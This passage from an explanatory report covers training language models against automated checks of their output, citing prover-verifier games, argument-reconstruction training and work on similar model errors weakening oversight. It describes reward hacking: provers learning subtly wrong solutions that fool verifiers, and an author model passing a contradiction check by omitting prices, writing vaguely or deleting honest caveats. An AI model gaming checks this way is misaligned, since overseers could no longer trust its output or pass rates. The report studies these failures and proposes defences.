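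Their experiments are small. In one, a model with a billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school mathematics questions, using its other answers as examples. Average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 46%, but finding that round requires the correct answers. After many rounds, the text sometimes became unnatural, which may mean that the model was making its answers predictable at the expense of other qualities. The researchers suggest stopping early, which requires some way to measure those qualities.

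### Learning from reconstructions

A developer can also train a model on the reconstructions that come before a check, as Ryu and colleagues did with the output of their GAAR engine. They trained small Qwen models to turn arguments into premises and a conclusion, then trained them on each of seven critical-thinking tasks. The table gives scores out of 100 for the four-billion-parameter model. They compared it with a version trained only on the task and a version trained first on the same argument texts without the reconstructions.

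| Task | Task only | Argument texts first | Reconstructions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument quality (WebisArgQuality20) | 39.4 | 41.1 | 41.0 |
| Argument quality (UKPConvArg2) | 92.4 | 92.5 | 92.8 |
| Argument quality (WebisCMV20) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Whether a conclusion goes beyond its premises | 52.0 | 49.9 | 52.5 |
| Choosing the implicit premise (ARCT) | 86.5 | 88.3 | 90.8 |
| Whether a legal argument is correct | 47.2 | 48.6 | 58.5 |
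| Logical reasoning | 74.1 | 78.3 | 79.0 |

Reconstructions raised the average by 3.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the argument texts alone. Nearly half of the total improvement came from the legal task. The ARCT result needs the same caution as BERT's, because these models also trained on ARCT. The model with eight billion parameters gained 2.4 points on average.

Training on long arguments made the models worse at these tasks, as did training on arguments with nine or more premises. Ryu and colleagues attribute this to the tests, in which only about a tenth of the arguments are long. The results therefore give little reason to expect training to improve forty-page memos.

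In these experiments, the models imitated finished reconstructions. Ryu and colleagues suggest that training could instead reward a model for the quality of its own reconstructions. They leave this to future work because it would need a more reliable way to evaluate reconstructions.

### Rewarding solutions that a small model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used a check as a reward to train a model to write legible solutions, meaning ones that a reader can easily tell are correct or incorrect. They used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers.

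When the reward depended only on the final answer, the model became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions that provers had written in earlier rounds.
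2. The prover practised two roles. In the helpful role it earned a reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.

Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and the contractors found them easier to judge. By the end they were as legible as the original model's solutions and much more accurate, but still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The mistakes in the sneaky solutions went from obvious to subtle, such as a single wrong equation in an otherwise sound calculation.

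Kirchner and colleagues also tried using the verifier's score as the only reward, which is their closest experiment to rewarding a memo for passing a check. In each round the prover eventually learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the researchers stopped once its accuracy had fallen below 20%. They then trained a new verifier that had seen these solutions. The prover generally needed longer to fool each new verifier, and some verifiers lasted the full 8,000 training steps. The contractors did not become noticeably better at judging the solutions, but that part of the study was a pilot with design flaws.

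To repair the verifier, the researchers always had to know which solutions were wrong. In mathematics they could compare the final answer with the correct one, but the desalination memo has no correct answer to compare against.

### Passing without improving

The author model could make the memo pass a search for contradictions in several ways that don't make it better:

- It could leave out the price of the pipeline. Claims 3 and 4 are consistent without it.
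- It could write that the budget "covers the main elements of the project", which is too vague to contradict any price.
- It could delete the warning that nobody can plan on long-range rainfall forecasts. The case for a new supply would no longer undermine itself, but it would still depend on a forecast that nobody can plan on.
- It could stop admitting that some of its estimates are probably wrong, since a strict checker might count that honest preface as a contradiction.

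ICM had a similar problem. Without the rule against contradictions, the search on Alpaca almost always ended with the same label on every example. This made each label perfectly predictable, but the labels didn't show which reply was better.

Such tricks also make a pass weaker evidence that a memo is sound. In the earlier calculation, half of the memos were sound, and 80% of the sound ones and 50% of the unsound ones passed. If training on the check raises the pass rate for unsound memos to 75% and changes nothing else, the share of passing memos that are sound falls from about 62% to about 52%.

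| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound memos that pass | 50% | 75% |
| All memos that pass | 65% | 77.5% |
| Chance that a memo is sound if it passes | 62% | 52% |
| Chance that a memo is sound if it fails | 29% | 44% |

A pass now barely changes the judge's initial estimate of 50%. A failure also means less, because a larger share of the memos that still fail are false alarms.

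The developer, however, sees only the second row. The pass rate would also rise from 65% to 77.5% if the check kept its original error rates and the share of sound memos grew from 50% to 92%. A memo that passed would then be 95% likely to be sound. The developer can't tell this excellent result from the useless one in the table by looking at the pass rate. Canavan and colleagues warn that unsupervised methods can likewise fail silently, because people use them where nobody has the correct answers.

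### When author and checker share a mistake

The author model can pass the checks without any trick if the checker shares its mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong about one premise in ten. If their errors are independent, one premise in a hundred will be a mistake that both accept. If the checker shares half of the author model's mistakes, the figure rises to one in twenty. Training on the results would remove the mistakes that the checker catches and reward the ones that both models make.

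In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance and accounts for which wrong answers the models favour and how confident they are.

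Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, even though the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% versus 51%). The preference remained when they controlled for accuracy, though it was weaker for the more capable judges.

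In a comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The models are now old, and the comparison measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. If the trend has continued, replacing a weak checker with a strong one from another company adds less independence than it appears to. Similar mistakes are probably less of a problem for checking the memo's budget, which takes only addition, than for checking its assumption about electricity prices, which two models may accept for the same bad reasons.

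### Ways to keep the check informative

One remedy is to keep retraining the checker on the author model's latest attempts. Kirchner and colleagues showed that this can work in mathematics if the checker is the right size. Training became unstable when the checker was 10,000 times smaller than the author model, and a checker of the same size did not become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that an author model can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a checker very similar to itself.

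A developer could also hold some checks back from training. If the author model earns rewards only for avoiding contradictions, the developer can measure whether its memos also contain fewer unargued assumptions. Wen's group similarly scored its assistants with a reward model that was not used in their training. Kirchner's group attacked its verifiers with provers that had trained on different rewards. The verifiers from the main game became harder to fool over the rounds, but those from a version that used only the verifier's score as a reward did not always improve. A held-out check loses its value if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the model passes it.

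Using several checkers should help if their errors differ. Canavan and colleagues combined the verdicts of up to 256 detectors, each looking for a different pattern in one model's activations. Of the methods tested, only some of these combinations favoured factual accuracy over political leaning, and no combination worked reliably across all the tests. The detectors all relied on the same model, so they provided only weak variety. A developer who wanted more variety could use Goel's measure to choose checkers whose mistakes overlap least with the author model's.

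To discourage omissions, a developer could list what the memo must contain, such as every major cost and at least three distinct options, and reduce the reward for each missing or vague item. The list has to be written before the author model starts, because penalizing anything that disappears between drafts would also punish the model for withdrawing a false claim. We can't judge how well this would work from the experiments with mathematics problems and short replies, since a one-paragraph reply has little to leave out.

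Expert audits would directly test whether a higher pass rate reflects sounder memos. Experts who read 20 randomly chosen forty-page memos (800 pages in total) should find about 18 sound ones if training has really raised the share of sound memos to 92%, but only about 10 if the author model has just learned to pass the checks. That difference is large enough to tell the two cases apart most of the time, provided the experts can recognise an unsound memo.
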